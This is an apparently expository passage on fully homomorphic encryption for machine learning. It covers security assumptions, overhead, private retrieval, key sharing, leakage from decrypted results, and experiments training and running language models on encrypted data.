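Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan call it embarrassing that, more than a decade after the first FHE schemes, researchers still have to assume circular security because nobody can prove it. They state one conjecture about encryptions of quadratic functions of the key, and prove that several well-known schemes are secure if it holds. They prove a weaker version, for linear functions, from ordinary learning with errors. These results do not carry over directly to the ring variant, which the practical schemes use. Micciancio and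 Vaikuntanathan also warn that cryptographers have tested these assumptions less thoroughly than usual. Researchers on program obfuscation had proposed similar assumptions, claiming that they resembled the ones behind FHE, and others soon broke those assumptions.

The gap was still open in August 2026. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Chosen-Ciphertext Security from LWE* (Yang, Yu and Susilo, 2026) strengthens FHE against more powerful attackers but keeps the circular assumption. *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption from Lattice Isomorphism* (Branco, Malavolta and Maradni, 2025) starts from a different problem, deciding whether one lattice is a rotated or mirrored copy of another, but also needs a circular version of that problem. The only known way to avoid a circular assumption uses program obfuscation, which has its own assumptions. No published attack exploits the key encryptions in the main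 FHE schemes. This gives some reassurance, but less than a proof would, and less than there is for learning with errors itself, which has been studied for longer.

### Why low overhead in theory can be slow in practice

In 2012 Gentry, Halevi and Smart proved that the overhead of computing on encrypted data can grow as a polynomial in the logarithm of the security parameter, λ (polylogarithmic growth). The overhead of earlier schemes had grown roughly as λ³·⁵, and then roughly as λ. They define overhead as the number of steps in the encrypted computation divided by the number in the unencrypted one, with both written as circuits (fixed networks of simple operations). A scheme with λ = 128 should take an attacker about 2¹²⁸ steps to break.

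The saving comes from packing many numbers into each ciphertext. One operation on a ciphertext takes time roughly proportional to λ, but the ciphertext has roughly λ slots, so when they are all full the time per number barely grows with λ. Real programs also have to combine numbers from different slots. Gentry and colleagues showed that the operator can rearrange the slots in any order with a series of rotations and masks whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of slots. Bootstrapping also works on full ciphertexts and takes a similar time per number, so the saving holds at any depth.

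The theorem assumes that ring learning with errors is hard. It also requires a circuit wide enough to fill the slots, with at least about λ parallel operations at a typical stage. Neural networks usually meet this requirement easily, since one layer may contain millions of independent multiplications.

The theorem describes only what happens as λ grows, but λ is more or less fixed in practice, so the result does not predict running times. For example, if λ is 128, its base-2 logarithm is 7, and 7³ is 343, so an overhead of (log λ)³ would be worse than an overhead of λ. The hidden constants could easily make it worse still. Gentry and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their polylogarithmic factors were "rather large" and that the practical benefit remained to be seen.

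Counting steps also leaves out the effect of hardware. An ordinary model runs on chips built for fast arithmetic on short numbers, while an encrypted one needs modular arithmetic on long numbers and must move megabytes of ciphertext in and out of memory. Trivedi (2026), in *Engineering Secure AI Systems with Lattice-Based Cryptography and Large Language Models*, estimates that encrypted inference for a small language model takes roughly 100,000 times as long as ordinary inference, and identifies memory capacity as a tighter constraint than arithmetic speed. No known theorem requires a slowdown anywhere near that large.

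### Work that the operator cannot skip

Comparing an encrypted circuit with an unencrypted one also leaves out the work that an ordinary program can skip. An ordinary search through a sorted list of a billion entries takes about 30 steps, while an encrypted search has to process every entry. Gentry explains in *Computing on the edge of chaos* that homomorphic evaluation always takes as long as the hardest possible input would. If the running time depended on the hidden data, the operator could learn something about the data by timing the computation. This worst-case running time follows from the definition of secrecy, so a better scheme cannot remove it.

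Many neural networks lose little from this restriction because they do the same arithmetic for every input. Mixture-of-experts models, however, contain many smaller networks called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them to run for each token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the router picks 8 experts out of 256. Under encryption, the operator cannot see which 8, so the direct method is to run all 256 and multiply the unwanted results by an encrypted 0. This takes 32 times as much expert computation. If the experts normally account for 80% of the computation, the whole model takes about 26 times as much, before counting any slowdown from the encryption itself. Telling the operator which experts to run would avoid the extra computation, but it would also reveal something about every token.

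An operator with many tokens to process could reduce the direct method's factor of 32. With 1,024 tokens, each expert receives 32 on average. The operator could give every expert exactly 64 places, use a fixed sorting procedure to move the encrypted tokens into them, and fill the empty places with dummies. This would only double the expert computation. However, encrypted sorting needs many deep comparisons, and any expert chosen by more than 64 tokens would have to drop some. The method also needs many tokens encrypted under one key. A model writing an answer produces its tokens one at a time, and Lim and colleagues note that combining queries from different users assumes that those users share a key.

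Text generation has a similar problem, because a model normally ends its answer with a special token that the operator cannot recognise under encryption. The operator can either always generate the maximum length, which might be ten times longer than a typical answer, or have the key holder tell it when to stop, which reveals the answer's length.

### Private information retrieval

The clearest lower bound on the work needed to hide a choice comes from private information retrieval, in which a client fetches entry i from a server's database without revealing i. The server could send the whole database. Homomorphic encryption can greatly reduce the amount of data sent, but Beimel, Ishai and Malkin proved in 2000 that, without preprocessing, the server's work must still grow in proportion to the size of the database. Okada, Player and colleagues explain in *Towards Practical Doubly-Efficient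 Private Information Retrieval* that if the server never touched an entry, it would know that the client had not asked for it.

This problem arises at a language model's first step, which is to look up a list of numbers for each token in a large table. Lim and colleagues report that existing encrypted systems avoid the problem by having users do this look-up on their own devices before encrypting anything. Users therefore need a copy of the table, which is part of the model.

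Preprocessing changes the bound, because the server can spread each entry's information over many places before any query arrives. *Doubly Efficient Private Information Retrieval and Fully Homomorphic RAM Computation* (Lin, Mook and Wichs, 2022) first turns the database into a polynomial. If a database holds 5, 2, 7 and 1 at positions 00, 01, 10 and 11, the polynomial 5 + 2x − 3y − 3xy gives the entry at each position, where x is the first digit and y is the second. The client encrypts the two digits separately, and the server evaluates the polynomial on the ciphertexts and returns the encrypted answer.

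Evaluating a long polynomial directly would still take time proportional to its length. Lin and colleagues therefore have the server build a large table in advance. The server can then compute the polynomial's value at any point by reading a few locations in the table. These locations depend only on the client's ciphertexts, so the server learns nothing new from which ones it reads. For a database of N entries, building the table takes time N¹⁺ᵋ for any fixed ε > 0, and each query then takes time polylogarithmic in N. The security proof assumes only that the ring learning with errors problem is hard.

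Lin and colleagues extend the method to general programs that can access memory in any order, but the extension needs the circular-security assumption. The server's own input, which could be a model's weights, stays in plaintext and needs preprocessing only once. A program that normally takes T steps then takes about T¹⁺ᵋ, times a polylogarithmic factor. In principle, an operator could therefore use 8 of a model's 256 experts without seeing which 8 or going through the rest.

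Nobody could do this in practice with current methods. Okada and colleagues estimated that a naive implementation of the retrieval scheme for about a million entries would need to store at least 10⁷⁸ numbers, close to some estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. With their optimisations, it would store about 5.3 × 10¹¹ numbers and make about 2.5 × 10¹² table look-ups per query. A scheme that goes through the whole database reads only about a million entries, though it does more work on each. Their program did run within minutes for a database of about 8,000 entries, and it becomes competitive if a client packs up to 65,536 requests into one query.

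### Who can read the result

In FHE, the output is always encrypted, so only someone with the key can read it. This suits a hospital that encrypts its own records and wants the results for itself. It also suits an institute that encrypts its questions and sends them to a developer, which runs its model on them and returns encrypted answers. The developer can't read the questions or the answers, and the weights never leave its computers.

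Even so, the returned ciphertext can leak information about the weights, because the standard security definition protects the key holder and not the operator. In the earlier toy example, the operator multiplied a ciphertext with a = (92, 66) by 7 and got (644, 462). A key holder that remembered the original could find the secret multiplier by division. The operator can prevent this by adding a fresh encryption of 0 that contains much more noise than the result does.

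Sharing a key is harder when an outside company runs the model and both the weights and the questions have to be encrypted. If the institute held the whole key, it could decrypt the weights as soon as it got hold of their ciphertexts. If the developer held it, the same would be true of the questions. Threshold decryption splits the key so that several parties must cooperate to read anything. For example, the toy key (3, 7) could be split into (900, 400) for the institute and (103, 607) for the developer, which add up to the key modulo 1,000. To decrypt the ciphertext with a = (92, 66) and b = 245, they would proceed as follows:

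- The institute calculates 92 × 900 + 66 × 400, which is 200 modulo 1,000.
- The developer calculates 92 × 103 + 66 × 607, which is 538.
- They add these to get 738 and subtract it from 245 to get 507, which reads as 5.

Neither share alone reveals anything about the key. The parties also have to generate the shares jointly, since anyone who handed them out would know the whole key. A related method, multi-key FHE, lets each party encrypt under its own key and combines the ciphertexts later. In earlier multi-key schemes the ciphertexts grew at least in proportion to the number of users. *Fully-Succinct Multi-Key FHE & Rate-1 Simulatable Threshold Decryption from LWE* (Afshar and Goyal, 2026) describes the first scheme whose ciphertexts stay the same size however many users there are, for computations of limited depth and under the standard learning with errors assumption.

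Threshold decryption sets who must agree to a decryption but doesn't restrict which ciphertexts they can decrypt. The two parties could decrypt the raw weights as easily as the final score, so each must check which ciphertext it is being asked to decrypt. If both shares are required, the developer can also block an unwelcome result by refusing to take part. Adding a third party and requiring only two of the three shares would remove this veto, but any two parties could then collude to decrypt without the third.

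### Functional encryption and obfuscation

In functional encryption, an authority issues a key for one function, and whoever holds that key learns the function's value on the encrypted data and nothing else. Gentry gives the example of a redaction policy, where a user's key opens only the parts of a document that the user has clearance to see. In a safety test, the developer could encrypt its weights once, and the institute could receive a key that reveals only the model's score on a fixed benchmark. The authority would still have to be trustworthy, because it could issue a key that reveals the weights.

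A natural way to build this is to put the ordinary decryption key inside a program that decrypts the data, computes the score and outputs only the score. The institute could run the program but must not be able to extract the key. Making a program that works normally but hides its secrets is called program obfuscation.

Perfect obfuscation is impossible for some programs, such as one that prints its own code. Cryptographers therefore aim for indistinguishability obfuscation, where nobody can tell which of two programs was obfuscated if both are the same size and always give the same outputs. Gentry explains that such an obfuscator hides at least as much as any other obfuscator of about the same complexity. He also describes how Garg and colleagues built the first plausible obfuscator of this kind and used it to construct functional encryption. Their method encrypts a program twice with FHE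 and adds a small obfuscated decryption program, which releases a result only if the user proves that it came from running the program correctly.

The foundations of obfuscation remain less settled than those of FHE. Brakerski, Döttling and colleagues derive obfuscation from circular security alone in *Factoring and Pairings are not Necessary for iO*, but they need a stronger form of circular security than FHE does. *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security* also builds on circular security and aims to resist quantum computers under an assumption that is simple to state. It lists several other recent attempts, some of which rest on new assumptions.

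More practical forms of functional encryption handle only simple functions. One type reveals inner products, which are sums of the hidden numbers after each is multiplied by one of the key holder's numbers. It can multiply a neural network's inputs by a weight matrix, since that consists entirely of such sums, but Trivedi points out that someone with enough different keys can recover the hidden numbers exactly without breaking the encryption. In the earlier one-layer example, the inputs were (0.1, 0.2) and the matrix had rows (1, 2) and (−3, −1). The two keys would reveal 0.5 and −0.5, and anyone who knew the rows could solve two equations to recover the inputs.

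Attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, does not fit this type because it multiplies hidden numbers by one another. According to Trivedi, the keys for a single attention layer would also take up four tebibytes (about 4.4 terabytes) with the settings that the security proof requires. Weaker security could make them about a thousand times smaller. An institute planning an encrypted evaluation today would have to hold the key itself or share it.

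### How a published result can reveal the key

Publishing a decrypted CKKS result can be dangerous even when the right party decrypts it. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that someone who sees both a ciphertext and its exact decrypted value may be able to calculate the key. An honest-but-curious operator can carry out this attack because it requires no cheating during the computation.

The toy scheme shows how published results can reveal the key. Suppose its messages are approximate numbers, as in CKKS, and the owner publishes 2.04 as the content of the ciphertext with a = (12, 45) and b = 555. At a scale of 100, 2.04 represents 204, so 12s₁ + 45s₂ must equal 555 − 204 = 351 modulo 1,000. This equation contains no error. The owner then publishes 3.03 for the ciphertext with a = (80, 21) and b = 690, which gives 80s₁ + 21s₂ = 387 modulo 1,000. The only solution with small numbers is the key,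 (3, 7). In the ring variant, a single ciphertext produces thousands of equations, so one result published in full precision can be enough to reveal the key.

With an exact scheme, the published result would have been 2 and 3, without the noise. CKKS cannot separate the noise from the message, so the published result contains both. The original security proof for CKKS is valid under a definition of security in which the attacker sees no decrypted results. A hospital that keeps its results to itself therefore does not face this attack. But if an institute tells a developer its exact average score, and the developer still has the ciphertext of that score, the developer might be able to decrypt all the questions.

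The remedy is to add fresh random noise to each result before releasing it, enough to mask the ciphertext's own noise. Rounding the score to a whole percentage also stops the simple attack above, but a value near a rounding boundary can still leak a little about the noise.

Threshold decryption needs the same remedy. When the institute announced its partial result of 200, it revealed an exact equation about its share of the key. *Tulva* (2026), a paper on practical threshold FHE, includes a theorem that bounds how much an attacker can gain from such leaks. The main term is proportional to √Q × B/χ, where Q is the number of leaks, B is a bound on the ciphertext's own noise and χ is the size of the added noise. Ignoring the other factors, reducing this term to 2⁻⁴⁰ for one leak requires added noise about 2⁴⁰ times larger than B, so the result loses 40 bits of precision. For a million leaks,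 the loss would be about 10 bits greater. The designer can compensate with a larger scale, but that requires a larger modulus and larger ciphertexts.

### Whether the operator ran the right program

FHE does not show which function the operator computed, so answers from a substituted model would still decrypt normally. Verifiable FHE adds a proof that the returned ciphertext came from running the agreed program on the ciphertexts the institute sent. The operator can produce this proof without the decryption key because the proof covers only operations on ciphertexts. If the weights are secret, the developer must first commit to them by publishing a short fingerprint, then use a zero-knowledge proof that refers to that fingerprint.

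Proving that an encrypted computation was done correctly is a severe problem, but one of engineering rather than theory. The proof takes a lot of computation because it has to cover every encrypted operation, including each relinearization and bootstrapping step. If encryption made a computation 10,000 times slower and proving made it another 1,000 times slower, it would run 10 million times slower overall. CKKS computations are especially hard to prove because CKKS repeatedly rounds numbers and changes the modulus, while most proof systems use exact arithmetic with a fixed modulus.

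A data owner can also mix in test inputs whose correct outputs it already knows, which the operator cannot recognise because they are encrypted. An operator that corrupts a tenth of its answers at random has a 0.9⁵⁰ chance, or about 0.5%, of passing 50 such tests. A hospital could easily check its own model this way. An institute usually does not know what someone else's secret model should output, so it can only check that the answers are consistent, and a developer that used a different model for the whole evaluation would pass.

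A malicious operator can threaten secrecy as well as correctness by observing how the owner reacts to altered ciphertexts. In the toy scheme, suppose the operator adds 45 to the b of an encrypted 2 and the owner's answer stays the same, but adding 46 changes it to 3. The operator then knows that the noise was exactly 4, which again gives it an error-free equation about the key. Yang and colleagues attach short proofs that ciphertexts are valid, to guard against attackers who can, within certain limits, get ciphertexts of their choice decrypted. Earlier schemes with this kind of protection needed assumptions beyond those of ordinary FHE, or an idealised model of hash functions.

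## Experiments in training on encrypted data

Each round of training, called an iteration, has three steps. The forward pass runs examples through the network, the backward pass computes the gradient, a measure of how much each weight contributed to the error, and the update adjusts the weights. One pass through all the training data is an epoch. Researchers have run these steps under encryption since 2018, always on models far smaller than commercial ones.

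### Why training is harder than inference

An operator that runs a finished model on encrypted prompts can often read the weights. In training, the weights depend on the encrypted data after the first update, so they must be encrypted from then on. Most multiplications then involve two ciphertexts, which makes them much slower. When Zhang and colleagues timed the CKKS encryption scheme on an H200, a data-centre GPU, multiplying two ciphertexts took 3.13 milliseconds, compared with 0.06 for multiplying a ciphertext by known numbers.

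Training is also a much deeper computation. Each iteration computes new weights from the old ones with a forward and backward pass, so if one iteration uses 10 levels, 100 iterations use 1,000. The operator therefore has to bootstrap the weights throughout the run, unless the data owner stays online to decrypt and re-encrypt them.

The operator also has to train without seeing the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. An engineer normally watches the loss, adjusts the settings if it jumps, and stops training when it levels off. An operator that sees only ciphertexts has to fix the number of iterations and the size of the updates in advance. It must also guess how large the hidden numbers will get, because the polynomials that replace other functions are accurate only within a chosen range.

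A wrong guess about the range of inputs can ruin a training run. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes training on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, with a polynomial that approximated square roots for inputs between 0 and 10. Training diverged after 10 iterations. An engineer working in plaintext would notice, widen the range and start again, but an operator working on encrypted data could go on computing for days and return a useless model. The data owner could occasionally decrypt the loss and tell the operator whether to continue, but the owner would then again have to stay online.

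### Early experiments

The first models researchers trained on encrypted data were logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs and convert the sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Pirillo and Colombo trace this work to two 2018 systems based on CKKS. Kim and colleagues used a levelled version without bootstrapping, which limited the number of training iterations, and Han and colleagues added bootstrapping.

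In 2019 Nandakumar and colleagues trained small neural networks with BGV, an encryption scheme that computes exactly on whole numbers. One network, with 64 inputs and two layers of 32 and 16 units between input and output, recognised digits with 96% accuracy. But its encryption settings gave well below 80 bits of security, and Glyph, a 2020 system, had 80 bits. The standard is now 128 bits, which takes about 280 trillion times as many steps to break as 80 bits. Weaker security also permits shorter polynomials, which make operations faster, so timings from these systems understate how long encrypted training would take at standard security.

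Other researchers trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, or had the client refresh the encrypted weights during training. Neither method lets a hospital send off its encrypted records and later collect a fully trained network.

### ReBoot

Pirillo and Colombo describe ReBoot as the first system to train multi-layer networks under CKKS encryption without help from the client. The operator sees the examples, labels, weights and gradients only as ciphertexts, but it knows the network's dimensions.

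ReBoot reduces the depth by replacing backpropagation, the usual training method, which sends an error signal from the last layer back through every earlier one. ReBoot gives each hidden layer its own small classifier, which predicts the label from that layer's output. The difference between the prediction and the true label updates only that layer and its classifier, so no error signal has to pass between layers. Computing the difference uses no levels because it only takes a subtraction.

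The table gives the levels that one iteration needs, calculated from Pirillo and Colombo's formulas for the forward and backward passes.

| Hidden layers | Forward pass | Backward pass, ordinary | Backward pass, ReBoot | Total, ordinary | Total, ReBoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 13 |
| 10 | 26 | 27 | 5 | 53 | 31 |

The saving is small for the networks actually trained, which had one to three hidden layers. Those networks used 24, 27 and 29 levels in total, of which bootstrapping took 16 each time, more than the training step itself. The saving would be much larger at 10 layers, but the forward pass would still get deeper with every added layer.

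To check the arithmetic, they trained the three-layer network on MNIST for about 400 iterations, both encrypted and in plaintext, and the accuracy matched throughout. The encrypted weights lost precision at the first bootstrapping, but the error then stayed at around 10⁻¹¹. Because encrypted training was slow, they used plaintext training for the remaining accuracy tests. The three-layer network's 96.77% on MNIST is therefore a prediction of what encrypted training would achieve, though a well-supported one. Ordinary backpropagation reached 95.03% on a network of the same size. Across six image and tabular datasets, the two methods' accuracies were usually within a few percentage points.

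The largest reported improvement over earlier encrypted systems, 6.83 percentage points, comes from a small dataset of penguin measurements and should be treated with more caution. An earlier system with two hidden units had scored 92.20% on this dataset. ReBoot scored 99.03% with 32 hidden units but only 81.18% with two, so the gain came from using a larger network. ReBoot can use a larger network because packing lets it add width with almost no extra computation until a ciphertext's slots run out.

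On a workstation with two server processors, one iteration took about 190 seconds with one hidden layer and 630 with two. At 630 seconds each, 400 iterations would take almost three days. A tiny network with hidden layers of four and two units took 621 seconds per iteration, compared with 5,034 seconds for an earlier TFHE-based system that does not use packing.

### Training with TFHE

Nicoletti, Pittorino and colleagues, in *Training TFHE-Based Neural Networks with Approximated Floating-Point Arithmetic*, tried to make TFHE more practical by allowing small errors in multiplication. Computers usually store a number as a fraction between 1 and 2 times a power of 2. To multiply 1.25 by 1.5 exactly, a computer needs the product of the parts after the decimal point:

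1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + (0.25 × 0.5) = 1.875

The method replaces the bracketed term with a constant, 1/16, and gets 1.8125. The multiplication then becomes a few additions of encrypted integers, with an error of at most about 7.3%. Training failed immediately without extra safeguards for numbers at or near zero.

Even with this shortcut, one multiplication takes a quarter of a second on a GPU and one addition almost a second. Training a network with 87 weights on 50 small images for three epochs took Nicoletti and colleagues 604 minutes, or four minutes per image per epoch. A convolutional network with 109 weights, which applies the same small filter across an image, took 1,774 minutes. The two networks reached 92.47% and 96.03% accuracy, respectively, and their weights were identical to those from a plaintext program doing the same arithmetic.

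Every larger network in the study ran only in plaintext. The most complex, an image classifier with 273,000 weights, reached 87.79% accuracy with approximate multiplication, almost the same as with exact multiplication. This shows that training can tolerate some arithmetic error, but training the encrypted version would take a projected 1.25 × 10¹³ minutes, or about 24 million years. Some parts of the calculation also needed exact multiplication. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, accumulated the errors until training diverged, so later updates do not always correct earlier mistakes.

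The slowdown from working without packing is clearest in a comparison with HE-SecureNet, a 2025 system that uses CKKS for the matrix multiplications and another scheme for the activation functions. Nicoletti and colleagues project that training a digit classifier with 118,000 weights would take about 20,000 years with their method and 4.7 days with HE-SecureNet. HE-SecureNet has slightly lower security, at 119 bits, but that difference can't explain a speedup of more than a million times.

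### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Training every weight of a language model under encryption is still out of reach, so researchers fine-tune finished models instead, training them further for a particular task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces the number of weights that change. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs X by a matrix W with 768 rows and 768 columns, which contains 589,824 weights. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction AB, where A has 768 rows and two columns, and B has two rows and 768 columns. The layer now computes:

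XW + (XA)B

Only the 3,072 numbers in A and B change during training. The correction affects every entry of W, but each row of the correction is a weighted sum of the two rows of B. Such a correction is usually flexible enough to adapt a model already trained on the language.

LoRA is especially useful under encryption because the frozen weight matrix W can stay in plaintext. Zhang and colleagues found that multiplying by an encrypted 768-by-768 matrix took 18.5 times as long as multiplying by a plaintext one.

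FELID fine-tunes a two-layer version of BERT, an older Google language model used for classifying text. The client encrypts its examples and sends them to a server, which updates the encrypted A and B matrices and an encrypted output layer. The server is honest-but-curious and already knows the base weights, but FELID hides the client's data and the updates from it. This would suit a bank adapting a public model, but it would not protect a model owner that wanted to keep the base weights from the server's operator.

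FELID uses the model design of an earlier system by Rho and colleagues, which packed each example separately, row by row. FELID instead interleaves a batch of 16 examples, placing their matching numbers next to one another, so the operator rarely has to rotate a ciphertext to add up its columns. In one layer, the multiplications involving three of the unencrypted weight matrices needed 480 rotations instead of 102,480. Shallower calculations also cut the bootstrapping operations for one batch from 2,300 to 919.

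A batch took 650.6 seconds on one H200, compared with 5,238 seconds for the earlier method. Bootstrapping now accounts for most of the runtime, at 407 seconds.

The eightfold speed-up is measured against Zhang and colleagues' re-implementation of the older method, not the system Rho and colleagues ran. Zhang and colleagues re-implemented it with their own software library to compare the two methods on the same hardware, but that library multiplies ciphertexts about five times more slowly on an H200 than the original, proprietary library did on a cheaper GPU. The original system reportedly took 202 hours on eight GPUs for one epoch of a task with roughly 105,000 examples, or about 56 GPU-seconds per example, compared with 41 for FELID. The improvement in the algorithm seems real, and combining it with the faster library might produce a much faster system.

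A full fine-tuning run on MRPC, one of the test tasks, would still take 8.7 days. The task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and it has about 3,668 training examples, so five epochs with batches of 16 come to about 1,150 batches. The same GPU would probably need less than a minute in plaintext, so the slowdown is likely to be more than 10,000-fold.

Zhang and colleagues tested the Gaussian and Epanechnikov kernels as the distance function that replaces softmax. Both give less weight to pairs of tokens that are further apart, and the Epanechnikov kernel ignores pairs beyond a certain distance. The table shows each plaintext LoRA score followed by the encrypted one.

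| Task | Rho and colleagues, Gaussian | FELID, Gaussian | FELID, Epanechnikov |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC: same meaning? (F1) | 0.8258 → 0.8147 | 0.8298 → 0.8255 | 0.8315 → 0.8323 |
| RTE: does one text imply another? (accuracy) | 0.5776 → 0.5993 | 0.6029 → 0.5957 | 0.6065 → 0.5921 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? (correlation with human ratings) | 0.8107 → 0.7997 | 0.8184 → 0.8155 | 0.8274 → 0.7824 |

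They conclude that encryption has little effect on the scores, but two of the tasks are weak tests of this. MRPC is scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the pairs with the same meaning that it finds. About two thirds of the MRPC pairs have the same meaning, so a model that always said yes would score about 0.8. On RTE, guessing gets about half the answers right, and none of these models does much better. STS-B is more informative because a model that gave every pair the same rating would show no correlation. The Gaussian version's score on STS-B hardly changed, but the Epanechnikov version's fell by 0.045.

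It is also unclear whether the encrypted scores came from complete encrypted runs. Zhang and colleagues label them as results of fine-tuning on ciphertexts but do not describe the runs. At the measured speed, five epochs on all three tasks with both kernels would have taken about eight weeks on their single GPU. That is feasible, but they measured the encryption error over only one training step. The timing is therefore better established than the final accuracy.

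### Keeping the client online

The French encryption company Zama takes a different approach, which avoids bootstrapping by having the client take part in every step. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, leave the LoRA matrices on the client's computer and give the server only the multiplications by the public base weights. For each of these multiplications:

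1. The client encrypts the layer's inputs x and sends them to the server.
2. The server multiplies them by the readable matrix W and returns the encrypted result.
3. The client decrypts Wx, adds its own LoRA correction and computes functions such as softmax in plaintext.
4. The client encrypts the result for the next multiplication.

The server never has to multiply two ciphertexts or approximate softmax. The depth stays the same however long training lasts, so the polynomials need only 2,048 coefficients, compared with FELID's 65,536. The client can also watch the loss, change the settings and stop training at any time. As in FELID, an honest-but-curious server learns neither the training data nor the LoRA weights.

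In return, the client has to stay connected. Each layer needs about four exchanges in the forward pass and a similar number in the backward pass, so a training step in a 16-layer model takes more than 100 exchanges. The messages are four to five times as large as the unencrypted numbers. The client does little arithmetic apart from encryption and decryption. Frery and colleagues estimate 86.5 million operations for a step with 16 tokens. Their formula seems to count the LoRA arithmetic for only one token, but correcting this still gives fewer than a billion operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

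The protocol is safe for the server only if the base weights are public. The client sees the product Wx of a weight matrix W and each input x it chooses, so after 2,048 suitable inputs it could solve for a matrix with 2,048 columns.

Frery and colleagues tested the protocol on Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta with about a billion weights. One training step on 16 tokens took 3,458 seconds on a laptop GPU. They compared encrypted and plaintext training for only five steps, and the losses were almost the same. To see whether training would converge, they ran 2,500 steps in plaintext with numbers rounded to 8 bits, as the encryption requires. With the best rounding method, the final error was almost the same as in ordinary training. Running 2,500 encrypted steps, even with only 16 tokens each, would have taken 100 days on the laptop GPU, though a faster GPU or several servers would shorten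 this.

### What a decrypted model reveals

Encryption protects training data only until someone decrypts the model. The weights depend on the data, and a model can memorise unusual examples. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on encrypted notes, then decrypts the model and puts it online. If the notes describe only one patient with a rare disease, a user might type the name of the disease and get the patient's name.

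Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by ensuring that no single record changes the model too much. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure that uses some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a result that has a 1% chance of occurring without a patient's record has at most about a 2.7% chance with it. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

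The usual method of training with differential privacy computes a gradient for each example, shortens any gradient longer than a set limit (clipping), averages the gradients and adds random noise. Clipping limits the influence of each example so that the noise can hide it. But clipping requires comparisons, square roots and divisions, which are slow under encryption. Zhou and colleagues put the depth at 24 per iteration, compared with about 8 for training without differential privacy. Polynomial versions of these functions can also fail outside the range they were designed for, and the privacy guarantee then no longer holds.

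Their alternative is to stop the weights from growing too large in the first place. They add a barrier term to the loss:

−λ ln(Θ − ‖w‖²)

Here ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights, Θ sets a limit and λ sets the term's strength. The term rises steeply as ‖w‖² approaches Θ, which pushes the weights away from the limit. Since the inputs also have a limited size, the designer can calculate in advance the range each polynomial must cover and the most one example can change a gradient. This makes clipping unnecessary and reduces the depth to 9. The client generates the noise and sends it encrypted, so the operator never sees it.

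One test trained a model to tell the digits 3 and 8 apart, with ε = 1, 128-bit security and 10 processor threads. One iteration on about 100 examples took 567 seconds with the new method and 7,997 seconds with the clipping method. The new method reached 93.97% accuracy and clipping reached 93.77%. Adding noise only to the finished model gave 73.87% accuracy, because it requires adding a large amount of noise once instead of small amounts many times.

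Zhou and colleagues also prove that training with polynomials can come close to the best possible model. They start from the observation that replacing functions in the gradient with polynomials is the same as minimising a slightly different loss, g, instead of the intended loss, f. Suppose the values of f and g differ by at most α, and their gradients by at most ζ. Suppose also that f has a single lowest point and curves upwards from it at a rate of at least μ. Without privacy noise, the final loss is then above its minimum by at most:

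2α + (ρ + ζ)² / 2μ

The designer chooses ρ, and the required number of iterations grows as 1/ρ². For example, if α = 0.01, ζ = 0.1, μ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.04. Training for 100 times as long reduces ρ to 0.01, but the bound falls only to about 0.026. Past a certain point, a better polynomial helps more than further training.

The proof applies as long as the weights stay where the polynomials are accurate, and the barrier keeps them there. But the combined guarantee for training and privacy covers only smooth, convex losses, such as the logistic regression loss. A neural network's loss is usually not convex, so neither ReBoot nor FELID has this guarantee.

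### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, is larger than these experiments and also changes every weight. A data owner that wanted to hide its text would therefore need every weight matrix to be encrypted. FELID and Zama's protocol are fast enough to test because they leave most weights unencrypted. ReBoot encrypts all its weights, but it has only trained small networks without attention.

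Pirillo and Colombo compared encrypted training with plaintext training over 400 steps, Frery and colleagues over five, and Zhang and colleagues over one. Pretraining also takes far more steps than these tests, and some failures appear late. In one of Frery and colleagues' plaintext runs, which used 8-bit numbers and a range fixed in advance, the loss fell normally for about 700 steps before training became unstable, so a five-step test would have missed the problem. Recalculating the range from the current numbers fixed the instability. A client that decrypts every layer can do this easily, but an operator working alone cannot see the numbers it would need.

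Adding layers may also increase the error. When Zhang and colleagues copied their model's layers to make a 12-layer version, the average error in one training step grew about twelvefold on MRPC, to a still tiny 3 × 10⁻⁷, and only doubled on STS-B. These results are encouraging for models of that depth, but one step cannot show how the error would build up over a long run.

None of these systems checks that the operator trained the model honestly. Testing the decrypted model on held-back records would show if it had learned nothing. But a malicious operator could add its own training examples, for instance to make a hospital's model miss tumours in any scan with a particular mark in the corner. The held-back scans would not contain the mark, so the model would pass the test.

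## Experiments in running language models on encrypted prompts

Running a trained model takes far fewer successive operations than training one, so researchers have been able to run much larger models under encryption than they have trained. Several groups have processed whole encrypted prompts with Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta with eight billion weights. The model runs thousands of times more slowly on encrypted prompts than on unencrypted ones.

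### The usual design

The client splits its prompt into tokens, looks up each token's embedding (a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B), encrypts the embeddings with CKKS and sends them to a server. The server passes them through the model's 32 layers, using weights it holds in plaintext, and returns an encrypted result that only the client can decrypt.

*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both sides are honest-but-curious. Under that assumption, the prompt and everything computed from it stay hidden from the server, but the prompt's length, the number of generated tokens and the choice of model are visible to it. The paper excludes clients that try to copy the model by querying it, and servers that return wrong results, which encryption alone doesn't prevent.

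This arrangement suits an institute that tests a model on the developer's own computers, but not a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company, because the cloud company can read the weights.

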